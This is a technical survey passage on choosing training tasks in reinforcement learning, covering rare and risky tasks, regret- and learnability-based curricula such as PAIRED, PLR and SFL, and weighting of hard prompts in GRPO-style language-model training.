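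The difference matters because episodes from the same trained agent are not independent evidence about the training method. If one run happens to produce a good agent, its episodes tend to have high returns. Suppose there are ten runs with 100 test episodes each, and returns have a standard deviation of 1 between runs and 2 within a run. The standard error of the average is then about 0.32, but a test that treats all 1,000 episodes as independent would use 0.07. A difference of 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be due to chance, would appear to be nearly 7 standard errors under that test.

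With five runs per method, a Welch test on run averages has at most eight degrees of freedom, so p < 0.0001 requires a difference of more than seven standard errors. That is possible if a baseline fails completely, but surprising for six baselines at once. Klink and colleagues, by contrast, report averages over 20 runs and a threshold of p < 0.01. RACGEN's ranking in the point-mass room may well be correct, but the reported p-values don't show how likely it is to hold for new training runs.

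### When oversampling preserves the average

RACGEN's stated goal is the average return under φ, but step 2 trains on a mixture. Suppose the primary curriculum has reached φ and supplies a share λ of the episodes. The agent then learns to maximise

λJ(π) + (1 − λ)E[V(c)], with c in the second term drawn from ϱ̃.

If ϱ̃ matches the α-tail, the second term is the CVaR over tasks. RACGEN therefore aims at a compromise between the average and the CVaR, even though Koprulu and colleagues say they don't optimise risk.

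In the earlier CVaR example, policy 1 fails badly on task B but has the higher average when B has a probability of 5%. Policy 2 has the higher average once B makes up more than 6.4% of training. If all the auxiliary episodes used task B, an auxiliary share of 1.5% would be enough to change which policy the agent learns.

Tasks don't conflict in this way if the policy observes which task it faces and has enough capacity and practice to do as well as possible on each one. The sampling frequencies then affect only how quickly the agent finds the best policy. RACGEN's experiments are close to this case, because the policy observes the door's position and width, or the gravity and wind. In the point-mass room, oversampling risky tasks raised the average, so lack of practice was probably a larger problem there than conflict between tasks.

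Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022), in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, work out what happens when the agent doesn't see everything. Let τ be what the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. The expected return of its policy from then on is proportional to

Σ φ(c) P(τ | c) V(c, τ),

where P(τ | c) is the probability of that history on task c, and V(c, τ) is the policy's return from that point. If the history fits only one task, the sum has a single term, and changing φ(c) multiplies the value of every policy by the same factor. The best policy stays the same, provided that training doesn't exclude any task altogether. If several tasks fit the history, changing their frequencies changes how the agent should weigh them.

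In one of their tests, the agent has to choose between an apple and a banana without knowing which is correct. The apple is correct in 70% of episodes and gives a reward of 3 when it is, while the banana is correct in the other 30% and gives a reward of 10. Always choosing the banana therefore averages 3.0, compared with 2.1 for the apple. If training makes the apple correct in more than 77% of episodes, the agent should learn to choose the apple, which is the wrong policy for the real distribution.

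Jiang and colleagues propose a correction called SAMPLR, which lets a curriculum choose tasks freely but changes the rewards and next states the agent trains on. At every step, SAMPLR resamples the task's hidden properties from the true distribution, given everything the agent has observed so far. A second simulator then computes the reward and next state for the agent's action under those properties.

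The test environment is a racing game with invisible black ice, which covers about 6% of the road on a typical training track. The table gives average returns over ten runs on longer tracks that the agent had never seen. PLR chooses tasks by an estimate of how much the agent could still improve. The "true ice" version uses the same curriculum for track shape but always draws the ice from the true distribution.

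| Amount of ice in the test | No curriculum | PLR | PLR with true ice | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True distribution | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

SAMPLR handled heavy ice much better without losing return under the true distribution, which strongly supports keeping the average as the goal. PLR's estimate favoured tracks with little ice, so the agent got less practice on ice than it would have with ordinary sampling. PLR's poor results are therefore not an example of too much caution.

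SAMPLR needs the true distribution of the hidden properties and a simulator that can restart from any state. Once its primary distribution has reached φ, RACGEN could use a simpler correction and weight each episode by φ(c)/[λφ(c) + (1 − λ)ϱ̃(c)]. No weight can exceed 1/λ, so if half the episodes came from each distribution (λ = 1/2), no episode would count more than twice. The update would again follow the true average, with less noise from rare tasks. But an accurate gradient of the average may not be enough, because it still led to the wrong policy in Paul and colleagues' cheetah experiment.

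Remedies other than more practice are also possible. Zhu and colleagues gained little from replaying the same few demonstrations, and Chen and colleagues add no extra practice. Their method masks the parts of an image that matter for the instruction and uses the altered images to teach a robot policy to rely on those parts. It adjusts the strength of this training to how often each task occurs. This addresses the policy's tendency to fall back on common movements, which extra sampling may not correct.

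### Choosing the family of distributions

RACGEN must assume a family for the target distribution, and both curricula must stay within it. In the point-mass experiment, RACGEN was given the correct family, the Cauchy distribution. When Koprulu and colleagues restricted it to normal distributions, it lost its lead over CURROT, which does not treat risk specially. Some of RACGEN's advantage therefore came from being given the shape of the tail. Koprulu and colleagues acknowledge that assuming the wrong family can lead to a worse policy, and they suggest combining CURROT with a version of the cross-entropy method that works for arbitrary distributions.

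Later work on curricula has mostly addressed other problems. *Proximal Curriculum with Task Correlations for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) chooses tasks that are neither too hard for the agent nor too unlike the target tasks. *Safety-Prioritizing Curricula for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) starts with tasks the agent can practise safely, then prioritizes performance, and finally moves toward the target distribution.

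*Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Sahraei Ardakani and Song, 2026) reduces the computation needed for self-paced training by using an approximate formula in place of the numerical search that each update normally requires to find the next distribution. While the agent's returns are too low, the formula moves the average task towards tasks on which the agent does well. Once the returns are high enough, it moves the average towards the target. The method matched or beat earlier curricula in environments including the point mass and lunar lander. But the formula applies only to normal distributions, so the method can't use the heavy-tailed family that helped RACGEN.

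*GACL* (2025) considers robots whose developers know the target distribution only from limited samples. This is closer to real-world conditions, where a small sample may not show whether the tail is heavy or light.

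## Choosing tasks by how much the agent can still improve

A low return can mean that the agent has neglected a task, or that nobody could do well on it. A method that samples low-return tasks can't tell these cases apart, and may spend much of its training on mazes with no path to the goal. Some researchers therefore use regret, the gap between the best achievable expected return on a task, V*(c), and the current policy's:

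regret(c) = V*(c) − V(c).

If success earns 1 and failure earns 0, V(c) is the agent's success rate p. Learnability, a related measure, is then p(1 − p) and doesn't require V*(c).

| Task | Return now (p) | Best return | Regret | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 0.98 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Neglected | 0.30 | 1 | 0.70 | 0.21 |
| Unsolvable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Choosing the task with the highest regret or the highest learnability selects the neglected task, whereas choosing the one with the lowest return selects the unsolvable task, where practice is useless.

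Objectives based on low returns have the same weakness. The worst return here is 0 for every policy, and so is the CVaR at α if unsolvable tasks make up at least a fraction α of the task distribution.

### Minimax regret

Under minimax regret, the best policy is the one whose highest regret on any task is lowest. The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the rule in 1951. In the table, the current policy's highest regret is 0.70. A more even policy, with success rates of 0.90 on the mastered task and 0.85 on the neglected one, is better under this rule because its highest regret is 0.15.

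The rule doesn't use task probabilities, so it works when φ is unknown and gives a rare task as much weight as a common one. This equal weighting can substantially lower the average return. If the mastered task has a probability of 94%, the neglected one 1% and the unsolvable one 5%, the more even policy reduces it from 0.92 to 0.85.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques et al., 2020) applied minimax regret to the choice of training tasks. In unsupervised environment design, developers specify which features of an environment can vary, and an algorithm chooses the tasks, usually called levels in this literature. Dennis and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, a minimax-regret policy succeeds on every solvable task. Suppose successes earn 8 to 10 points, depending on speed, and failures earn 0 to 2. A policy that succeeds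 wherever success is possible has a regret of at most 2 on any task, while a policy that fails on even one solvable task has a regret of at least 6 there. Training for average return might still produce the second policy if the failed task were rare enough and failing it allowed more speed elsewhere. The theorem assumes that a single policy can succeed on all solvable tasks, so it doesn't apply when tasks conflict.

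### A second agent as the yardstick

The best achievable return is usually unknown. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, estimates it with a second agent, the antagonist. The agent that developers actually want to train is the protagonist, and a third network, the adversary, builds the tasks. Each round has four steps:

1. The adversary builds a task, for example by placing the walls, start and goal of a maze.
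2. Both agents attempt it several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It trains the adversary and the antagonist to raise this estimate, and the protagonist to lower it.

On an impossible task, the protagonist and the antagonist both fail, so the adversary gains nothing. If the reward also favours speed, the adversary gains most from the easiest task that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't. Tasks should then become harder gradually as the protagonist improves.

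Dennis and colleagues tested the agents on unseen mazes designed by a person. PAIRED's agents succeeded in 40% of attempts at one difficult maze and 18% at another. Agents trained against an adversary that minimised their return succeeded in 10% and 0%, and agents trained on random layouts solved neither maze.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the antagonist's skill. If the antagonist also fails on a hard but solvable task, the estimated regret is zero. Luck can also make the estimated regret positive when neither agent is better. If both succeed half the time and the antagonist gets two attempts, its best return averages 0.75, which gives an estimated regret of 0.25.

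PAIRED's guarantee also depends on conditions. The protagonist has a minimax-regret policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its own strategy, and if the adversary and antagonist together respond optimally to the protagonist. Training may never reach such an equilibrium, which could partly explain why PAIRED scored lower than RoML in Greenberg and colleagues' experiments. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (2023) reports that more varied behaviour and copying between the two agents made PAIRED perform about as well as its main rivals, which replay stored tasks.

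Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, replaced the task-building network with a probability for each task on a fixed list, and added a bonus for spreading the probabilities out. They proved that a version of this training converges to a point where neither the agent nor the task chooser can gain much from small changes. The proof covers regret but not learnability, and their practical algorithm departs from the proof's assumptions. The algorithm beat earlier methods in two of three environments.

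### Prediction errors as a score

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, avoid the second agent. Their method, PLR, scores each task by how badly the critic predicted the return. At each step t, the critic's one-step error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ),

where V(s) is its prediction of the return still to come from state s. PLR adds up the errors from t onwards, giving later ones less weight, and averages the absolute value of this sum over the episode.

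The reasoning is that the agent's results vary most on tasks at the limit of its ability, so the critic often mispredicts them. On tasks far beyond its ability, the agent fails every time and the critic correctly predicts failure, so these tasks get a low score even if they are solvable.

At the start of each episode, PLR either draws a new task or replays an old one. In a replay, the chance of choosing a task depends partly on its rank by score and partly on how long ago the agent last tried it, because old scores become unreliable. PLR only requires a way to recreate tasks the agent has seen. On Procgen, a set of 16 video games with computer-generated levels, PLR improved results on unseen levels in ten games. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still uses this replay scheme.

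Later versions of PLR estimate regret more directly, using one of two scores. Positive value loss (PVL) counts only the errors where the agent did better than the critic predicted. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) is the highest return the agent has achieved on the task minus the critic's prediction, averaged over the episode. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (2021) modified PLR to give it a guarantee like PAIRED's at equilibrium. The modified version, robust PLR, scores new tasks but trains only on replayed ones.

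### Do the scores track regret?

In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested these scores in JaxNav, a simulation in which a robot steers around obstacles using distance sensors. They collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1, and calculated the scores for each. MaxMC was unrelated to learnability and rose slightly with the success rate. PVL was weakly related to learnability, but so noisy that levels the robot had already mastered often scored high.

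They suspect that the critic is the cause, because the robot sees too little of its surroundings for the critic to predict its return. To see how this could happen, suppose the only reward is 1 for success at the end, without discounting. At the start, an accurate critic predicts p, the probability of success. The agent beats this prediction by 1 − p with probability p, so PVL averages p(1 − p), which is the learnability. After the agent's first success, MaxMC is 1 − p, which is the regret.

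Suppose the critic can't tell tasks apart, so it predicts the same value m for all of them. The average PVL on a task is then p(1 − m), which is highest on tasks the agent always solves. MaxMC is 1 − m on every task the agent has solved at least once, however well the agent does on that task now.

The levels each method stored for training show the consequence. ACCEL extends PLR by making small random changes to stored levels.

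| Levels in JaxNav | Mean learnability | Mean success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 0.01 | 69% |
| PLR with PVL | 0.01 | 85% |
| PLR with MaxMC | 0.02 | 84% |
| ACCEL with MaxMC | 0.01 | 97% |
| Chosen by learnability | 0.22 | 59% |

The highest possible learnability is 0.25. PLR and ACCEL did little or no better than random sampling on this measure, and the agents could already solve most of the levels they practised on.

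### Sampling for learnability

Rutherford and colleagues therefore select tasks by learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the agent's chance of a success to learn from and 1 − p is its room for improvement. *Proximal Curriculum for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2023) derived a similar rule for simple learning problems. In Schaul and colleagues' analysis of plateaus, the same expression, written u(1 − u), is the factor that shrinks the gradient, so sampling by learnability favours tasks where the gradient is large.

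By default, the Sampling For Learnability (SFL) algorithm runs the current policy on 5,000 random levels and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. It trains for 50 updates on a mixture of these and new random levels, then selects a new set. The extra evaluations need no gradients and can run in parallel, so training in JaxNav took only 46 minutes, compared with 42 for PLR.

SFL can only select tasks that appear in its random sample. A family of tasks with a total probability of 0.0001 appears in about 39% of samples of 5,000. If SFL selects one task from the family, the family fills one of the 1,000 stored levels, about ten times its natural share. SFL discards that task at the next rebuild unless the family comes up again.

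To measure robustness, Rutherford and colleagues draw 10,000 random levels, remove the unsolvable ones, and run each agent ten times on every remaining level. They then rerun each agent on the α% of levels where it did worst and report its average success rate in these new runs. This average is the CVaR over tasks at tail fraction α.

The second set of runs matters because the worst scores in the first are partly due to bad luck. *Is It the Curriculum or Just the Easy Start?* (Gilewicz, Galus and Wojdas, 2026) gives an example with 2,000 levels, where the agent's true success rate on every level is 50%. With four attempts per level, the lowest-scoring quarter of levels averages 19%. New attempts on those same levels would average about 50%.

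In JaxNav, all methods had similar average success rates, but SFL did better on the worst levels over a wide range of α. In Minigrid, a simpler maze environment, most methods performed about equally on hand-designed test mazes, and only the worst-level test showed a difference, with SFL ahead. SFL also led in JaxNav with four robots and in XLand-Minigrid, where the rules of the game vary.

Two further tests suggest that the choice of score explains much of this lead. PLR and ACCEL improved when they used learnability instead of MaxMC. In single-robot JaxNav, a version of SFL that scored levels by 1 − p, with all unsolvable levels removed beforehand, matched ordinary SFL. For solvable levels, 1 − p is close to the true regret, so true regret worked well as a score there and only the estimates failed. But scoring levels this way requires a list of solvable levels, which developers rarely have.

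The exact shape of the learnability curve seems less important. Moving its peak from a success rate of 0.5 to 0.6 improved results slightly. Treating all levels with success rates strictly between 0 and 1 as equally good did worse than SFL but beat PLR and ACCEL in JaxNav.

### A larger comparison on walking robots

Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing tasks on five simulated four-legged robots, with five training runs each. The tasks differed in their slopes, stairs, gaps and roughness. The table shows success rates for two of the robots, Go1 and Barkour, on random terrain at a quarter of full difficulty and on structured terrain that was not used in training.

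| How the method chooses tasks | Go1, random | Go1, structured | Barkour, random | Barkour, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, full difficulty range | 34.9% | 30.2% | 20.9% | 22.3% |
| Random, easy only | 61.6% | 38.6% | 59.5% | 28.3% |
| Harder after success | 62.3% | 45.8% | 60.1% | 42.8% |
| Robust PLR with PVL | 45.9% | 38.3% | 33.5% | 37.0% |
| Robust PLR with learnability | 45.1% | 40.5% | 31.1% | 45.2% |
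| PAIRED | 28.9% | 37.3% | 23.0% | 27.1% |

Learnability has no clear advantage over PVL on random terrain. On Barkour's structured terrain, it scores eight points higher than PVL and ranks first among the fourteen methods. The method tested is PLR with learnability as its score, not the full SFL procedure. One possible reason PVL does better here is that the critic sees a map of the terrain's height, so it can tell tasks apart.

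Training only on easy terrain beat both versions of PLR on random terrain, though these test levels are fairly easy. On structured terrain, this training did much worse than the "harder after success" rule, a simple curriculum common in robotics. The rule makes a robot's terrain harder when at least half of its attempts succeed, and easier when the robot covers less than half the commanded distance. The rule was among the best methods in 13 of 20 comparisons, more than any other method. It needs no estimate of regret, but like learnability, it tends to keep the agent at intermediate success rates, so its results support the idea behind learnability, though not necessarily its formula.

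On four of the five robots, the methods that did best on the hardest quarter of the random levels were also among the best on average. So choosing tasks better improved both measures on those robots, without the trade-off that comes with CVaR training.

### When rare tasks expose a wrong goal

Neglected tasks can also hide the fact that a competent agent has learned the wrong goal. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a simulated mouse that is rewarded for finding cheese in a maze. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner, so a mouse that always runs there does almost as well as one that looks for the cheese. Only mazes with the cheese elsewhere show the difference.

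Let q be the share of exposing tasks in training, and scale returns to lie between 0 and 1. A policy that is perfect on all other tasks and earns nothing on the exposing ones loses at most q in average return. Real training stops some ε below the best possible average. If q is at most ε, training can stop at the corner-seeking policy, which can then fail badly where the cheese is usually not in the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that such a policy can exist, but not that training will find it.

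Their second theorem concerns minimax regret and assumes that the policy sees the whole task, so an ideal policy has zero regret on every task. A policy within ε of the minimax optimum then has a regret of at most ε on every task, and therefore on average under any other distribution of the same tasks. Both theorems use the same ε, but coming within 0.01 of the best return on every task is much harder than doing so on average. Average-return training could give similar protection if it were precise enough, but with q = 0.001, the overall average regret would have to be below 0.00001 to guarantee an average regret below 0.01 on exposing tasks.

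The experiments varied q from 0.00001 to 0.1 in three grid worlds and tested the agents on exposing tasks. In the second world, the cheese usually lies on a dish. In the third, the mouse collects keys to open chests. There are usually more chests than keys, so the mouse may learn to collect keys it doesn't need.

Agents trained on randomly sampled tasks learned the wrong goal in the first and third worlds until q reached about 10%. In the second world, 1% was enough to prevent this. Training that selects tasks by regret generally worked at lower values of q. In the first world, every regret-based version found the cheese at 1%, and some did so at lower values. These methods selected exposing tasks far more often than those tasks occurred in the original distribution.

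The most robust version was ACCEL given the exact best return for each maze, which the researchers calculated with a separate algorithm. It learned the right goal in all three worlds at every positive q they tested. The other versions failed once exposing tasks became rare enough. With keys and chests, ACCEL did worse than random sampling when it estimated the best return from the agent's own past returns. Exposing tasks have few chests, so the agent rarely gets a high return there by chance, which makes the estimated regret too low.

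Choosing tasks by low return would also find many of the mazes that expose a wrong goal. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that maximising the worst expected return across tasks can leave the agent with the wrong goal if even the best possible return on some tasks is low. Their results also depend on the reward being correct in the tasks that expose the wrong goal, and developers may have thought least about those tasks.

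### Tasks the agent has never solved

Learnability can miss the tasks where an agent most needs help. A task with a success rate of 0.1% has a learnability of 0.001, the same as a task with a success rate of 99.9%, although true regret would rank the harder task first. In ten attempts at the harder task, the agent will probably never succeed, and the measured learnability will then be exactly zero, like that of an impossible task.

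SFL relies on practice at intermediate tasks to raise the success rate on harder ones. This works if difficulty rises smoothly. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) describes mazes where it doesn't. Most random mazes that contain a key and a locked door have another route to the goal, so the agent can ignore the key. In a small share of them, the door blocks the only route, so the agent must learn a new skill.

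PVL overlooks such mazes because it ignores outcomes worse than the critic predicted, and MaxMC overlooks them until the agent has succeeded once. Mead and colleagues' score takes these worse-than-predicted outcomes into account. Suppose the critic predicts a return of 0.2 at the start and 0.7 after the agent picks up the key, but the agent fails to reach the goal. If the environment is deterministic and the predictions are accurate, a better policy could reach the key every time and expect at least 0.7 from there, so the regret is at least 0.5. This score outperformed PVL and MaxMC in their experiments, and it needs fewer runs than measuring success rates. *TRACED* (2025) instead improves the estimate of regret by adding the agent's error in predicting how the environment will change.

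But a critic can overestimate the return from an impossible maze. Mead and colleagues therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This brings back part of the blind spot, because a solvable maze that the agent has always failed gets no priority, however much the agent could gain from it.

### Regret that no policy can remove

Regret can also be high on a task where the agent has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped maze with the goal at either the left or right end, hidden from the agent. The correct choice earns a reward of 1 and the wrong one −1. Guessing earns 0 on average, so the regret is 1 on both versions, and no policy can lower it on one without raising it on the other. Ordinary mazes in the same collection have a regret of at most 0.9.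 A method that always picks the tasks with the highest regret will therefore train the agent only on the T-mazes, and the agent may never learn the others.

Learnability would not solve this problem. An agent that guesses succeeds 50% of the time in each T-maze, so both have the highest possible learnability.

The effect was severe in a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The training method could show the agent the answer or hide it, and rewards and penalties were ten times larger when it was hidden. Robust PLR, using exact regret as its score, trained agents almost entirely on games with the answer hidden. Its agents guessed at random in those games, as they should, but did poorly when they could see the answer.

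Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains on the highest-regret tasks for a fixed period. It then excludes tasks that look the same to the agent as those, and repeats this on the rest while preserving the agent's behavior in the earlier situations. In the lever game, agents trained with ReMiDi always chose correctly when they could see the answer and did no worse when they couldn't. The method requires knowing which observations each set of tasks can produce, which is often impractical.

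They designed these experiments to produce irreducible regret, and acknowledge that it hasn't been a major problem in many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to the usual regret estimates being too inaccurate for a method to keep selecting the same tasks, so better estimates could make the problem more common.

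## Rare and hard prompts in language-model training

Developers use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other work that a program can check. Each prompt is a task, and each answer the model writes is an episode. The reward is 1 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected return on a prompt is the model's success rate p.

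A near miss gets no reward, so a model can attempt a hard prompt many times without learning from it. How often this happens depends on how the algorithm turns rewards into updates.

### Groups without a signal

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is one of the most popular algorithms for this kind of training. It does without a critic and compares several answers to the same prompt instead. The model writes a group of N answers, often 8 or 16, and answer i gets the advantage

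Aᵢ = (rᵢ − m) / s,

where rᵢ is its reward, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable.

If a share p̂ of the answers is correct, then m = p̂ and s = √(p̂(1 − p̂)). Each correct answer gets an advantage of √((1 − p̂)/p̂) and each wrong one gets −√(p̂/(1 − p̂)). *Beyond Variance* (Pang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of one correct answer among eight, where the correct answer gets an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong one gets −0.38. A rare success therefore has a strong effect when it occurs.

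If all eight answers are wrong, m is 0 and so is every rᵢ − m. All the advantages are then zero, and the rewards give the update no direction. (A small constant added to s prevents division by zero.) The same happens when all eight answers are correct. Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, call these silent groups. The probability of a mixed group, which does give a signal, is

1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ.

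| Success rate p | Chance that a group of eight is mixed | Average number of groups per mixed one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99.2% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 33.7% | 3 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | 13 |
| 0.001 | 0.8% | 125 |

With two answers per group, the formula gives 2p(1 − p), which is twice the learnability score from the previous section. With eight answers per group and ten passes through the prompts, a prompt whose p stays at 0.01 has a 55% chance of producing at least one mixed group. The chance falls to 8% if p stays at 0.001.

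Silent groups are common. When Sha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on randomly chosen problems, 38% of groups in the first ten updates were silent. As a model improves, more of the silent groups contain only correct answers. In *Composition-RL* (2026), the model eventually solved about three quarters of 12,000 training problems on every attempt, leaving roughly 3,000 that could still provide a training signal.

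DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards groups whose answers all receive the same reward and generates new groups until the batch is full. In Sha and colleagues' tests, it generated 8,256 answers to obtain the 3,840 it trained on. This keeps every batch informative, but unsolved prompts still contribute nothing.

### Why the difficulty weight vanishes at both ends

Let gᵢ again be the direction in parameter space that makes answer i more probable. Averaging Aᵢgᵢ over a group gives

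√(p̂(1 − p̂)) · (g₊ − g₋),

where g₊ and g₋ are the average directions for the correct and the wrong answers. The square root acts as a weight on the prompt. It is highest at p̂ = 0.5 and falls to zero at 0 and 1, where the group has no contrast between right and wrong.

GRPO's objective doesn't itself undervalue hard prompts. Heckel, Soltanolkotabi and Thramboulidis (2026), in *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, explain that GRPO in effect maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p instead of the average success rate. On this scale, raising a success rate from 0 to 10% counts about 3.2 times as much as raising it from 45% to 55%. The weight on hard prompts vanishes because a model that rarely succeeds has few correct answers to learn from, as in Schaul and colleagues' plateaus.

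Small groups make the problem worse. With very large groups, a prompt at p = 0.01 would have a fifth of the weight of one at p = 0.5. With groups of eight answers, it has about an eighteenth on average, because in most of its groups every answer fails and there is no training signal. RLOO, a similar algorithm that doesn't divide by s, gives it about a twenty-fifth.

Liao, Gao and colleagues (2026) argue in *MCPO* that this weighting does not fit the data. In their training run, most prompts had success rates near 0 or 1, and few were in the middle, where the weight is highest. They also object to giving mastered prompts zero weight. When the model had answered a prompt correctly 16 times out of 16, its average success rate on that prompt was only about 95% after the next update. They attribute the drop to forgetting, but part of it must be selection. A model with a constant 95% success rate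 on a prompt will get all 16 attempts right 44% of the time, and will then average 95% on the next test without having forgotten anything.

### Three things that can be rare

Most training sets contain each prompt once, so rarity in the sense used so far applies to kinds of prompt rather than individual prompts. Papers on language models also use "rare" and "heavy-tailed" to describe low success rates and unusual answers.

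| What is rare | Example | What training can observe |
|---|---|---|
| A kind of prompt | A few chemistry questions in a set that is mostly mathematics | Its share of the set, if the prompts have labels |
| Success on a prompt | An olympiad problem that the model solves once in 500 attempts | The share of correct answers, which is usually 0 in a group of eight |
| One particular correct answer | An unusual proof of a theorem that the model normally proves another way | Nothing until the model happens to write it |

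As with rare and risky tasks, any of these can occur without the others. For example, a model may solve a prompt 90% of the time but almost never use one of the valid methods.

A common kind of prompt can still be rare in effect if it is hard. Suppose half the prompts have a success rate of 0.5 and half a success rate of 0.01. If the algorithm samples eight responses per prompt and discards groups whose rewards are all equal, the hard half supplies only 7% of what remains. *Multi-Task GRPO* (2026) reports this problem in training that gave more weight to the tasks on which the model did worst. One of these tasks lost many of its prompts to the filter, so it had less influence than its assigned weight. The paper's remedy is to keep sampling until each task has its intended share of the filtered batch.

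### Rare kinds of prompt

*DISCO Balances the Scales* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports the clearest experiment on frequency. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on 4,000 prompts from four domains: film-review classification, mathematics, factual questions and science questions. In one version, each domain supplied 25% of the prompts. In four others, one domain supplied 75% and the other three about 8.3% each. The table groups their accuracy figures by how common the tested domain was in training, and includes two tests for mathematics.

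| Test | 75% of training | 25% | 8.3% (three versions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 90.9% | 89.6% | 87.8–89.4% |
| School mathematics | 59.0% | 57.9% | 55.3–56.9% |
| Competition mathematics | 24.4% | 23.8% | 22.5–23.5% |
| Factual questions | 16.6% | 14.9% | 13.9–14.2% |
| Science questions | 48.3% | 47.4% | 45.9–46.6% |

Accuracy fell in all fifteen comparisons when the share of training dropped from 25% to 8.3%, but never by more than 2.7 points. Another small model, Qwen3-0.6B, was much more sensitive. Its accuracy on competition mathematics was 43.4% when mathematics dominated training and 22.3% when factual questions did. As in the robot experiments on uneven demonstrations, a smaller share also meant fewer examples, so the test doesn't separate the effect of lower weight in training from the effect of less varied examples.

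As a remedy, Zhou and colleagues multiply the rewards in each domain by log(1 + 1/share), where share is the domain's share of the training prompts. A prompt from a domain with an 8.3% share then counts about three times as much as one from the domain with 75%. A second factor gives more weight to prompts with low success rates. Together, the factors gave the best average on five of six models. The gain over GRPO was 4.4 points on Qwen3-0.6B and at most 1.7 on the others. When Qwen3-0.6B trained mostly on factual questions, its accuracy on film reviews rose from 57.9% to 82.6%.

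However, the frequency correction contributed little by itself. In tests on three other models, it changed the average by −0.3, 0.0 and +0.7 points. It also requires domain labels, so it can't find a rare kind of prompt that nobody has labeled. *QoQ-Med* (2025) applies a similar combination of frequency and difficulty to clinical data, but finds the groups partly by clustering.

*Vero* (2026), a study of training on images, also varies the share of each kind of prompt. It sets these shares by properties such as the length of the model's reasoning or the size of the images, and one version drops a category completely. Neither this design nor Zhou and colleagues' reproduces a heavy tail, in which hundreds of kinds of prompt might each make up 0.1% of the total.

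### Giving hard prompts more weight

Other researchers keep the same mix of prompts but give the hard ones more weight. Heckel and colleagues divide rᵢ − p̂ by p̂ instead of by the standard deviation. The weight on a prompt is then 1 − p̂, which is highest for the hardest prompts. When every answer is wrong, each gets an advantage of −1, so the model becomes less likely to repeat its mistakes, although the update contains no information about what a correct answer looks like.

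A model with 3 billion parameters, trained on number puzzles with 16 answers per prompt, started at a success rate of 2.5%. It reached about 80% with this weighting, compared with 74% under both GRPO and a weighting that treats all difficulties equally. By its formula, the equal weighting also penalises answers in groups where every answer is wrong, so the penalty alone doesn't explain the gain. In two other experiments, the model started at a success rate of 30% or 40%, and the choice of weighting made no noticeable difference.

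In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) adapt a method that minimises the loss of the worst-performing group. They group prompts into bins by difficulty, using each prompt's pass@8, which is how often at least one of eight answers is correct. Prompts move between bins as the model improves, and the grouping requires no labels.

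Prompt-GDRO, the first of the paper's two methods, keeps a running average of the loss in each bin and gives bins with higher loss exponentially more weight, up to a cap. Averaging within each bin prevents a large bin from dominating just because it contains more prompts. Although the paper describes this as a sampler, the algorithm draws prompts as before and uses the weights to multiply their advantages. A silent group's advantages are all zero, so multiplying them still provides no training signal.

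The loss in the printed algorithm is also a doubtful measure of difficulty. Before the model changes, the advantages in each group cancel, and the average loss consists only of a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In practice, most of the weight went to bins with a pass@8 between 60% and 90%. If attempts are independent, this corresponds to a success rate of 11% to 25% per answer, which is hard but far from hopeless. (One caption calls the lowest bin solved, which contradicts the definition of the bins.)

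The second method, Rollout-GDRO, changes how many answers the model writes for each prompt while keeping the average at four. Panaganti and colleagues prove that, under a simple model of noise in the update, the best number of answers per prompt is proportional to the square root of the bin's variance. A bin with four times the variance should therefore get twice as many answers per prompt. Unlike Prompt-GDRO, Rollout-GDRO can turn silent groups into mixed ones. At p = 0.05, going from four answers to eight raises the chance of a mixed group from 19% to 34%.

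The two methods ran separately on 14,100 mathematics prompts. The table gives pass@8 at the best checkpoint of each run.

| Model size | GRPO | Prompt-GDRO | Rollout-GDRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 50.7% | 55.7% | 56.1% |
| 4 billion | 56.3% | 63.7% | 62.3% |
| 8 billion | 62.0% | 67.6% | 67.8% |

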